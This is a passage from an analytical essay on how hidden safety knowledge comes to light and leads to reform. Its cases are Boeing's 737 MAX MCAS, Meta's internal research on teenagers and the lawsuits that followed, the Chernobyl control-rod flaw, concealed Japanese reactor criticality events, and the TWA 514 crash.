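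Boeing continued to play down MCAS. According to the statement of facts, Forkner's former colleague and successor misled the Aircraft Evaluation Group about what he had known. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots only need to read printed material about MCAS, and argued that the system did not affect flight safety. The FAA doubted that this would be enough and wrote back on 1 March. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed nine days later, after another faulty sensor activated MCAS four times.

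### Why the first crash did not ground the aircraft

By the end of 2018 the FAA knew that MCAS had probably contributed to the deaths of 189 people, and its risk assessment implied many more deaths. According to FlightGlobal, the House committee made the assessment public on 11 December 2019, nine months after the aircraft was grounded.

The assessment predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or one about every 2.9 years (45 ÷ 15.4), according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). In late 2018 the fleet had only about 250 aircraft, judging by the number without a working warning. At the same risk per aircraft, a fleet of that size would have a fatal crash about once every 56 years (2.9 × 4,800 ÷ 250).

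Given this rough calculation, officials might have thought they had time. The FAA made the assessment to set a timetable for fixing MCAS, according to Good Morning America, and Boeing was already working on new software. Dickson acknowledged that the risk was unacceptable, but Aerospace America reported that the agency believed its emergency directive was enough for the time being.

The second crash came three months later. By those figures, the chance of a crash in that time was less than one in a hundred, even allowing for new deliveries. It is more likely that the FAA's assumptions were wrong than that it was very unlucky.

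Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than that in 2012, but the FAA apparently did not know. Of the two airline crews known to have faced the fault by December, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Neither had seen the directive, but their experience was still poor support for such an optimistic figure.

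The first crash could also be blamed on the airline and its pilots, because Lion Air had a poor safety record and both Boeing and the FAA emphasised the pilots' mistakes. The second was harder to blame on the airline, because experienced American pilots had praised Ethiopian Airlines' training. Two similar crashes also suggested a fault in the aircraft, and the second showed that the directive had not solved the problem. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of this new information on officials from the effect of the additional deaths.

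On 11 March the FAA still had no plans to ground the aircraft. China, the European Union and Canada grounded it first, and the FAA followed on 13 March after identifying similarities between the crashes. Some other regulators might have acted in December if they had seen the risk assessment then, though this is speculation.

| | MCAS at low speed | Sensor warning | FAA risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
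| Event | March 2016 | May 2017, entry into service | 11 December 2018 |
| Inside knowledge | 15 November 2016 | August 2017 | 11 December 2018 |
| Exposure | 10 November 2018 | After the Lion Air crash | 11 December 2019 |
| Concealment period | Nearly 2 years | More than 14 months | 1 year |
| First external reform | 7 November 2018, emergency directive | None by September 2020 | 13 March 2019, grounding |

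The grounding came before the public saw the risk assessment, so the case is an exception to the claim that reform needs publicity. But the FAA had kept the assessment to itself for three months without grounding the aircraft, which also counts against relying on a regulator's private knowledge. The case is not a fair test of full confidential reporting, because Boeing had still not told the FAA everything.

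### What changed after the second crash

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and had limited its power so that pilots could always overcome it. The FAA also required a working sensor warning on every aircraft and simulator training for pilots. These changes dealt with the causes of the crashes. Boeing had begun the software work after the Lion Air crash, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second crash.

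The House committee began its investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash and published its findings in September 2020. The committee found what it called a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, and concluded that the FAA had failed in its oversight. Three months later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill. Among its main provisions:

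- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail.
- Flight manuals must describe such systems and explain what crews should do if they malfunction.
- The FAA must approve the individual company employees who carry out certification work on its behalf, and companies must not interfere with them.
- Employees of aircraft manufacturers gain stronger protection when they report safety problems.

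The first two rules closely match what Boeing had left out about MCAS. The third addresses another of the committee's findings. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the 2012 simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

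The deaths probably put the law on Congress's agenda, and the documents that investigators uncovered helped shape what it required. Harm and disclosure together therefore explain the reform better than either does alone. Without the internal messages, Congress might have responded to the crashes by demanding better software or better pilots, rather than setting rules about what manufacturers must disclose.

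Congress later relaxed part of the law. Boeing had obtained an exception from a requirement for a modern system that ranks cockpit alerts by importance, because of the cost of adding one to the 737. The law ended such exceptions for aircraft certified after December 2022. As that deadline approached, Congress exempted two more versions of the 737 MAX and required other safety improvements instead.

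### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The company accepted a total of $2,513.6 million:

- $1,770 million in compensation for airlines, which included payments it had already made to them.
- $500 million for the families of the people who died.
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty.

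The penalty was less than a tenth of the total. It equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, and was the lowest amount that sentencing guidelines suggested. Such a penalty alone does little to deter concealment, because a company that expects to pay it only if caught still gains on average. The compensation and the cost of the grounding were much larger deterrents, but they arose from the crashes, without which the deception might have cost Boeing nothing.

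Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

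Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but on 5 December the judge rejected the deal, objecting to its terms for choosing and supervising a monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement worth more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

Families of the victims challenged the outcome, but a federal appeals court ruled against them on 31 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The court held that Boeing's breach had made the challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, that the department had not violated its duty to consult the families about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect on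 18 June. Boeing therefore has no conviction for the conduct it admitted.

Civil cases can still produce payments and evidence. According to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight.

### Hidden knowledge or scattered knowledge

Forkner is the only person prosecutors tried over MCAS. They accused him of defrauding airlines by deceiving the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat and that its engineers had not kept him informed. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

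The verdict does not show that Boeing's admissions were false. The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved a particular fraud by one man beyond reasonable doubt, while Boeing had accepted responsibility for what its employees did together. But the company's statement is weaker evidence against Forkner than it looks, because Boeing signed it to avoid a trial and promised not to contradict it. Blaming two pilots also suited senior managers.

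There is good evidence that knowledge of MCAS was scattered. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign. He told the committee that he did not know then that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Knowledge was also scattered at the FAA, where the head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, was unfamiliar with the details of the risk assessment a year after the agency made it.

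The statement of facts alleges that Forkner and his colleague hid a change that mattered for training, but not that they knew about the 2012 test or the danger of relying on one sensor. Other employees had the evidence of danger but may not have known what the Aircraft Evaluation Group believed. If concealment strictly requires that the responsible people knew how serious the matter was, the case for it is strong on the training decision and the sensor warning, and weaker on the risk of a crash.

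Scattered knowledge is only a partial defence, however, because a company can keep a regulator ignorant without any one person planning it. Boeing had recorded the test result in multiple documents, and its financial interest in avoiding simulator training gave employees a reason not to connect the facts.

Prosecutors needed evidence of a crime, so they concentrated on who had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group and left out much of the engineering. The committee examined subjects from cockpit design to factory schedules, but its Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's dated emails and test records are strong evidence even for readers who dispute its conclusions, but it gives less weight to innocent explanations. An FAA draft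 review of February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the rules in developing MCAS, and the committee treated that finding as a reason to change the rules.

Neither investigation established what Boeing's most senior leaders knew before the crashes. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that subsidiaries of Norwegian Air, which accuse Boeing of overstating the aircraft's safety, have asked a judge to order testimony from a former executive. They believe he can explain what top leaders heard while Boeing was developing the aircraft.

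## Facebook's research on teenagers in leaked and court documents

On 14 September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's researchers had found that Instagram, the company's photo-sharing app, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and passed them to the newspaper and to Congress. At Boeing, by contrast, crashes had led investigators to the company's files. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following month, replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research.

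Nobody disputes that Facebook did the research and kept it private, but people disagree about what it found and how much of the reform since the leak is due to the leak itself.

### What the researchers asked teenagers

Facebook's researchers held focus groups and ran surveys on Instagram and well-being, mostly in 2019 and 2020. The company's head of research described these studies in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), which defended the company.

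The focus groups involved 40 teenage Instagram users in the United States and Britain who already struggled with body image, self-esteem, low mood or similar problems. According to one slide, teenagers in every group blamed Instagram, without prompting, for rising anxiety and depression. The sample was small and chosen from teenagers who were struggling, so it cannot show how common that view is among teenagers generally. The same teenagers also described Instagram's overall effect on them as positive.

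In the surveys, researchers first asked teenagers whether they had experienced any of a list of problems, then asked those who had whether Instagram made the problem better, made it worse or had no effect. The best-known figure comes from the second question, in which 32% of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. A 2019 slide shortened this to "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", which reads as one in three of all girls. The share of all girls must be smaller. If half of them had reported a problem with their bodies, for example, 32% of that half would be 16% of all girls.

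The company published these answers from girls who reported each problem:

| Problem | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |

Body image was the only one of the 12 problems on the slide for which more girls answered "worse" than "better". Boys did not answer "worse" more often than "better" for any of the problems.

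A figure on suicide caused similar confusion. The *Journal* reported that 13% of British teenagers and 6% of American teenagers who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury put the share at about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or roughly 26 of 2,605. Both are correct, because the *Journal* counted only teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, and most of those surveyed did not. The *Journal*'s figures are more useful for judging Instagram's effect on vulnerable teenagers, and Raychoudhury's for judging how many teenagers overall blame it for such thoughts.

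The company also rounded in its own favour. Raychoudhury wrote that teenagers were roughly three times more likely to say Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse, but the American numbers were 346 for better and 137 for worse, a ratio of about 2.5.

### What the answers can show about cause

These surveys recorded how teenagers explained their feelings, but a teenager cannot observe how she would have felt without the app. A girl who feels worse after using Instagram may have compared herself with the people in the photographs, or she may have opened the app because she was already unhappy. The surveys also missed anyone who had given up Instagram because it upset them.

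Raychoudhury was therefore right that the research "did not measure causal relationships", but the same defence described the results as showing that Instagram "helps many teens". Without measuring causation, the research cannot prove either that Instagram harms girls with body-image problems (the 32%) or that it helps girls who feel sad (the 57%).

The answers were still a good reason to run an experiment, in which researchers ask some people to stop using an app and compare them with similar people who keep using it. Facebook ran such a study in 2020, but the public did not learn of it until 2025.

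### What executives said in 2021

At a House of Representatives hearing in March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research showed that using social apps to connect with other people can have positive effects on mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook left its internal studies out of its reply and said it kept them confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

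None of these statements is clearly false. Most girls in the surveys said that Instagram had helped or made no difference, and Zuckerberg said only that social apps can have benefits. But the executives left out the one problem on which their researchers had found more harm than benefit, although the senators had asked about that kind of finding. Parents could not have learned of it from anything the company said.

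Facebook had a better excuse than DuPont, which withheld its 1981 data from a regulator entitled to receive them. No law required Facebook to report such findings, and it told the senators that it was withholding its studies. Its decision not to publish still counts as concealment because staff understood the result well enough to put it in a headline.

### The company's case against the *Journal*

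On 29 September 2021 the company released the two slide presentations behind most of the newspaper's claims, with notes explaining each slide. Its defence went beyond the denominator of the 32%:

- Researchers had deliberately highlighted the worst results, because the purpose of the work was to find problems to fix.
- They had written the slides for colleagues who knew the limits of the methods, so the headlines left out caveats.
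- The company and outside academics had discussed the good and bad effects of social media in public for more than a decade.
- The research had led to changes in the product.

The first two points are strong. A company that looks for its worst results will have alarming slides, and a reader who sees only those slides will get too bleak a picture. The third is weaker, because nobody could have learned from general remarks about social media that girls who disliked their bodies were more likely to say Instagram made the feeling worse than to say it made it better.

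After Haugen testified to the Senate, Zuckerberg made a broader argument in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, asking why Facebook would create an industry-leading research programme if it "wanted to ignore research". This is a fair reply to the charge that Facebook did not care about harm, but it does not answer the charge of concealment, since a company can study a problem seriously and still keep the results from the public.

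### What followed the leak

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2021 | Facebook pauses Instagram Kids, a planned version for children under 13 |
| 30 September 2021 | Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 5 October 2021 | Haugen testifies to the same subcommittee |
| 18 November 2021 | A group of state attorneys general announces an investigation of Instagram |
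| 24 October 2023 | The states sue Meta in federal court |
| 26 October 2023 | Britain's Online Safety Act becomes law |
| 30 July 2024 | The US Senate passes the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House does not vote on it |
| September 2024 | Meta introduces Teen Accounts, with automatic restrictions for teenagers |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta |
| 26 August 2026 | Meta settles with 47 states |

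Facebook's decision to pause Instagram Kids is the clearest effect of the leak. Forty-four attorneys general had asked the company to abandon the project in May 2021, but it continued until 13 days after the *Journal*'s article. The earlier opposition made the project easier to drop, but the timing is hard to explain without the leak.

The British government had set out plans for its law in 2019 and published a draft bill in May 2021, four months before the leak. It was responding to publicly known harm, especially the death in 2017 of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed material about suicide and self-harm online. Haugen testified to the parliamentary committee examining the draft and may have strengthened the argument for the bill, but Britain would very probably have passed some version of it anyway.

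Meta introduced Teen Accounts three years after the leak and 11 months after the states sued. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company describes them as part of its longstanding work for parents and teenagers. The lawsuits and new laws abroad are a likelier reason for the timing, though no published evidence separates their effect from that of the company's own plans.

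Some earlier changes had made little difference. In December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate, Instagram introduced an optional reminder to take a break. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, testified that only 0.165% of teenagers turned it on, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. He said his manager told him not to worry because the team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

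The leak led to hearings in Congress but no comparable law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced in February 2022, would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. It passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 and then stalled. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece, Zweifel-Keegan described the terms of the 2026 settlement as a framework that lawmakers had long sought "but could not require".

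The leak probably had its largest effect through the state lawsuits, because investigators learned from it what to look for. The states' complaint cited Meta's internal reports, emails and discussions among researchers as proof that the company knew millions of Instagram users were under 13, according to Platformer. Lawsuits also exposed material that Haugen had not leaked, through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In New Mexico's case, discovery produced an email that Zuckerberg wrote the day after the *Journal*'s article.

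### What later documents added

The most important addition was a 2020 experiment that Meta called Project Mercury. School districts suing the company described it in court filings that became public in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings accuse Meta of then ending the research without publishing the result.

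Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and staff had argued at the time that bad publicity about Facebook had influenced the answers. This is a reasonable concern, since people know when they have left Facebook and may expect to feel better if they have heard that it is harmful. The study also concerned Facebook, not Instagram, and the published description does not single out teenagers. But a flawed method is a reason to repeat the study with a better one. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already found in a larger experiment, published in 2020, that people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier. Outsiders therefore knew the general result, but not that Meta had found it too.

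| | Instagram survey | Project Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2019, alarming finding | 2020, alarming finding |
| Inside knowledge | 2019 | 2020 |
| Exposure | 14 September 2021 | November 2025 |
| Concealment period | About 2 years | About 5 years |
| First external reform | 27 September 2021, pause of Instagram Kids | None clearly traceable to the study |

Other documents concerned the number of "likes" a post receives. Research suggested that getting few likes was associated with worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. In 2020 Meta tested hiding the counts in an experiment called Project Daisy. Platformer reports that Meta declined to make hidden counts the default, and that the states presented evidence that it expected hiding them to cost 1% of its advertising revenue. That would be about $840 million a year, based on its 2020 advertising revenue of about $84 billion.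 The company has long maintained that the study was inconclusive, and in 2021 it gave users the choice to hide the counts.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 that another large internal study had documented widespread harmful experiences among young Instagram users. He testified that Meta had restricted the findings internally and had not disclosed them to the public (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

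In September 2025 the exposures reached Meta's virtual reality products. Aggregoctt's *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that two current and two former employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety. *Former Meta researchers* reports that one of the researchers, Cayce Savage, told a Senate hearing that the company knew its virtual reality platform was full of underage children and ignored it. Jason Sattizahn, who testified at the same hearing, accused the company's lawyers of controlling what researchers could study.

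These accounts come from people in dispute with Meta, which called them a false narrative built from a few examples. Meta also pointed out that privacy law can require a company to delete information it has collected about children under 13 without a parent's consent. That might explain why some records disappeared, but not why lawyers would edit a researcher's conclusions.

### The trials and settlements of 2026

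The first two verdicts came on 24 March in New Mexico and 25 March in Los Angeles, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). New Mexico's attorney general had accused Meta of presenting its products as safe for teenagers while knowing the dangers. In August a court there ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, as Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies appealed.

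The states' own trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and the two sides settled eight days into it, after more than two years of negotiations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), the company must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms. A separate settlement with Texas added about $1 billion.

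California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18:

- A default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift.
- A default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., again subject to a parent's permission.
- No display of like counts.
- No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
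- The option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised.

The ban on like counts is the best evidence that outside pressure mattered. Meta had tested the change in 2020 and declined to make it the default, then accepted it during a trial in which the states were seeking roughly $200 billion. The leak alone had not been enough. The settlement came nearly five years after the *Journal*'s article, and the immediate pressure was the threat of court-imposed damages.

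Boeing's aircraft kept flying for only three days after the second crash. One reason for the difference is that investigators can connect a wreck to a faulty sensor more easily than anyone can show that Instagram caused a particular girl's depression. The science remains contested. Haidt and Rausch argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* (World Happiness Report, 2026) that the harm is large enough to affect whole populations. Meta cites a 2023 study that found social media had little influence on mental health compared with bullying, lack of family support and dissatisfaction with school.

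Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, the design that keeps adding posts as a user reaches the bottom of the screen. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

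Thousands of lawsuits by individuals, school districts and local governments continue. In October 2026 Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of another Los Angeles trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). That month a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about privacy and hate speech, not harm to teenagers.

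### Does exposure discourage internal research?

Facebook's critics relied on research that the company had paid for. If Facebook had never asked girls about their bodies, there would have been no slides on the subject to leak. If companies are punished through leaks and lawsuits only when they study harm, executives may reasonably conclude that avoiding such research is safer.

In an email to senior executives on 15 September 2021, the day after the *Journal*'s article, Zuckerberg wondered "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube deliberately avoided looking into them. *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article from The Verge, describes the exchange, which became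 public in February 2026 through the New Mexico case.

Facebook's executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called trying to understand these issues "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting the work to areas clearly linked to the company's products. Guy Rosen, who led work on harmful content, set out options ranging from centralising the research teams to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralising, partly to control who could see the results.

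Researchers describe tighter control after the leak. Six weeks later, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics such as children, race and harassment. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, whose communications with the company can be exempt from disclosure in court, and advised them to be careful with words such as "illegal". Sattizahn (2025) told the Senate in written answers that lawyers had reviewed and edited almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. He was told that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results.

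Meta replied that its lawyers had long advised researchers and that this was uncontroversial. Savage (2025) disputed this, writing that the lawyers had prevented some work and altered other work afterwards to obscure its findings. If so, the leak made the company's research less useful even to its own staff, who could no longer rely on reports to describe what researchers had found.

There is also good evidence that Meta did not stop its research completely. Meta said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Instagram still had a teen well-being team in 2022 and 2023, and Sattizahn's complaint about edits to his reports implies that he was still writing them. Meta also worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 US election, and gave up any power to restrict their findings, according to Meta's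 *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). However, that project began before the leak, so it shows little about what research the company was willing to start afterwards.

Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020, before Haugen's leak, so the leak cannot explain that decision. Academics were also complaining of obstruction by December 2021, according to Financial Times' *Investigating Facebook* (2021), and some of those disputes predated the leak. Meta already had reasons to avoid unwelcome results, including its reputation and revenue, and the leak probably strengthened them. Platformer states that Meta "dramatically curtailed" internal research after the leak but gives no figures. A yearly count of studies by topic, from before and after 2021, would be better evidence than testimony from either side.

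The leak made publication less attractive to the company. In 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because the leak had shown that people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The confusion over the 32% figure partly supports his view. But Facebook could have avoided much of that confusion by publishing the full results, with the denominators, before others published the headline figures.

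Avoiding research may also protect a company less than Zuckerberg supposed. The Los Angeles jury found YouTube negligent along with Meta, although Zuckerberg had thought YouTube was escaping criticism by not doing such research. On the other hand, only Meta has agreed to pay the states billions of dollars, and the states' complaint cited Meta's internal records.

One way to reduce a company's incentive to stay ignorant is to require research. The settlement does this in part by creating an independent foundation to study social media and well-being, using data from Meta users who consent. The settlement does not bind TikTok, YouTube or Snap.

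## Hidden near-misses that happened again elsewhere

Pairs of similar events can help show whether disclosing the first would have prevented the second, if the people involved in the second had not heard about the first. A single hidden accident cannot show this. One such pair occurred at Soviet reactors, one at Japanese reactors and one at American airlines. The airline case led the US government to set up a system for sharing reports of near-misses.

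### Control rods before Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 followed an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and a worrying test result at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. All three plants used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor that used water to cool the fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons that drive the chain reaction. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier account and reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission.

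The RBMK's cooling water also absorbed neutrons, so the reaction could speed up when the water boiled into steam. Its control rods made this worse. Operators lowered the rods into the core to slow the reaction, but each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. If operators started an emergency shutdown with the rods fully raised, the following happened:

1. Each graphite section began in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it.
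2. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core.
3. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived.
4. The extra heat made more steam, which sped up the reaction again.

The effect was dangerous only when too few rods remained partly lowered. Engineers measured this reserve of partly lowered rods as an equivalent number of rods. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a reserve of about 30 rods strongly slowed the reaction, but with a reserve of seven it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

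On 30 November 1975, an accident at Leningrad's first reactor destroyed a fuel channel, one of the tubes that hold the fuel, and released radioactive material. The staff had been running the reactor with a reserve well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but according to the Soviet commission, experts whom the ministry appointed in May 1976 understood that the design was at fault. Nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants.

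Those plants did receive a new rule requiring them to shut down if the reserve fell below 15 rods. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core. They did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina and Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the design, warned that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction. In February 1984 the chief designers told every RBMK plant in writing that they intended to let operators fully raise no more than 150 rods, out of 211 at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. But the limit never entered the operating instructions, and nobody explained the danger to the staff. The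 IAEA found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

During a test at Chernobyl, the reserve had fallen to about eight rods when an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40, for reasons the commission could not establish. Alarms for a rapid rise in power came three seconds later, followed after another six seconds by a signal that fuel channels had burst.

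A full explanation in 1984 might have prevented this. The commission thought that staff who understood the danger might have refused the task of guarding against it by hand. But the operators probably did not know how low the reserve was that night, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took several minutes. The proposed limit of 150 rods would also have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods. Changing the rods, as engineers had suggested in 1983, was a better remedy because it did not depend on what operators knew.

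There is also some doubt about how much the rods contributed. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods could not have destroyed it without some other disturbance, although the institute stood to benefit from that conclusion. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but noted that other faults, such as a failed pump or a broken fuel channel, could have led to an almost identical accident.

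Soviet officials continued to hide the rod effect after the explosion. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, a reactor safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director that the reactor's design was to blame, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. But in August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and did not look for alternatives. Some Western analysts then found that the Soviet data could not easily explain such a fast rise in power, and suggested the rods as the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in autumn 1987.

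By then the government had already acted. Within six weeks of the explosion it announced that operators must keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, and it doubled the minimum reserve to 30. The designers later replaced the rods. The explosion therefore prompted the remedy, not the later disclosure of the rod effect. This supports the claim that visible harm drives reform.

### Two chain reactions in Japan

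The accidental start-up of a reactor at Shika in June 1999 was probably not Japan's first. On 2 November 1978, during an inspection of the third reactor at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, five of its 137 control rods slipped out of position. In 2007, TEPCO and Toshiba, which built the reactor, concluded from testimony and surviving data that this may have caused a chain reaction lasting seven and a half hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents*. A TEPCO manager called a chain reaction extremely likely, but the company could not be certain.

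Both events came to light through the search of company records that the regulator had ordered in 2006, not through a leak or a victim. White reports that TEPCO's admission of unreported emergency shutdowns pushed other companies to admit theirs. TEPCO disclosed the 1978 event on 22 March 2007, a week after Hokuriku Electric admitted the one at Shika, according to Japan Press Weekly's *7 1/2 hour-long N-plant criticality accident concealed for nearly 30 years* (2007).

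When the regulator shut the Shika reactor on 15 March, it also ordered Hokuriku Electric to submit the report that the law had required in 1999, and it warned other power companies, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Hokuriku's competitors thus learned of its mistake almost eight years late, and more than 28 years after TEPCO's 1978 event.

TEPCO could have warned the rest of the industry 21 years before Shika. The evidence that a warning would have helped comes mostly from the smaller rod incidents in between. The companies blamed several of these on mistakes with the valves that drive the rods, according to Japan Press Weekly, which is linked to the Japanese Communist Party and critical of the companies' conduct. Staff at Shika also operated equipment wrongly during an inspection. The same mistake kept recurring, and other companies could have copied the procedure that TEPCO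 revised after its 1993 incident.

It is less clear what TEPCO could have told them about 1978, because the published accounts do not establish whether its staff realised at the time that a chain reaction had started. If the staff thought that some rods had merely slipped, their report would have left out the chain reaction, which was the most important part.

Hiding the Shika accident may also have done harm elsewhere. Rods slipped at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2000 and at another plant in 2003. If Hokuriku Electric had reported honestly in 1999, both plants would have had a recent and frightening reason to check their valves. The 2000 incident also suggests that TEPCO's own fix had not spread even within the company.

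### The hill near Dulles Airport

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, hit Mount Weather in Virginia while descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, and all 92 people on board died. An air traffic controller had cleared the crew for the approach 44 nautical miles from the airport, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. The overhead view on their chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. The captain noticed the figure on the way down but decided it did not apply.

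Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). United had recently started a programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously, and it used the crew's report to warn its own pilots. It did not warn other airlines, and no system existed for doing so. United seems to have had no plan to hide the danger, so this counts as concealment only in the broad sense that the report was not published.

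The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, learned of the United flight during its inquiry into the crash. In its report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, the agency praised United's programme but called it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not led to an investigation and a wider warning.

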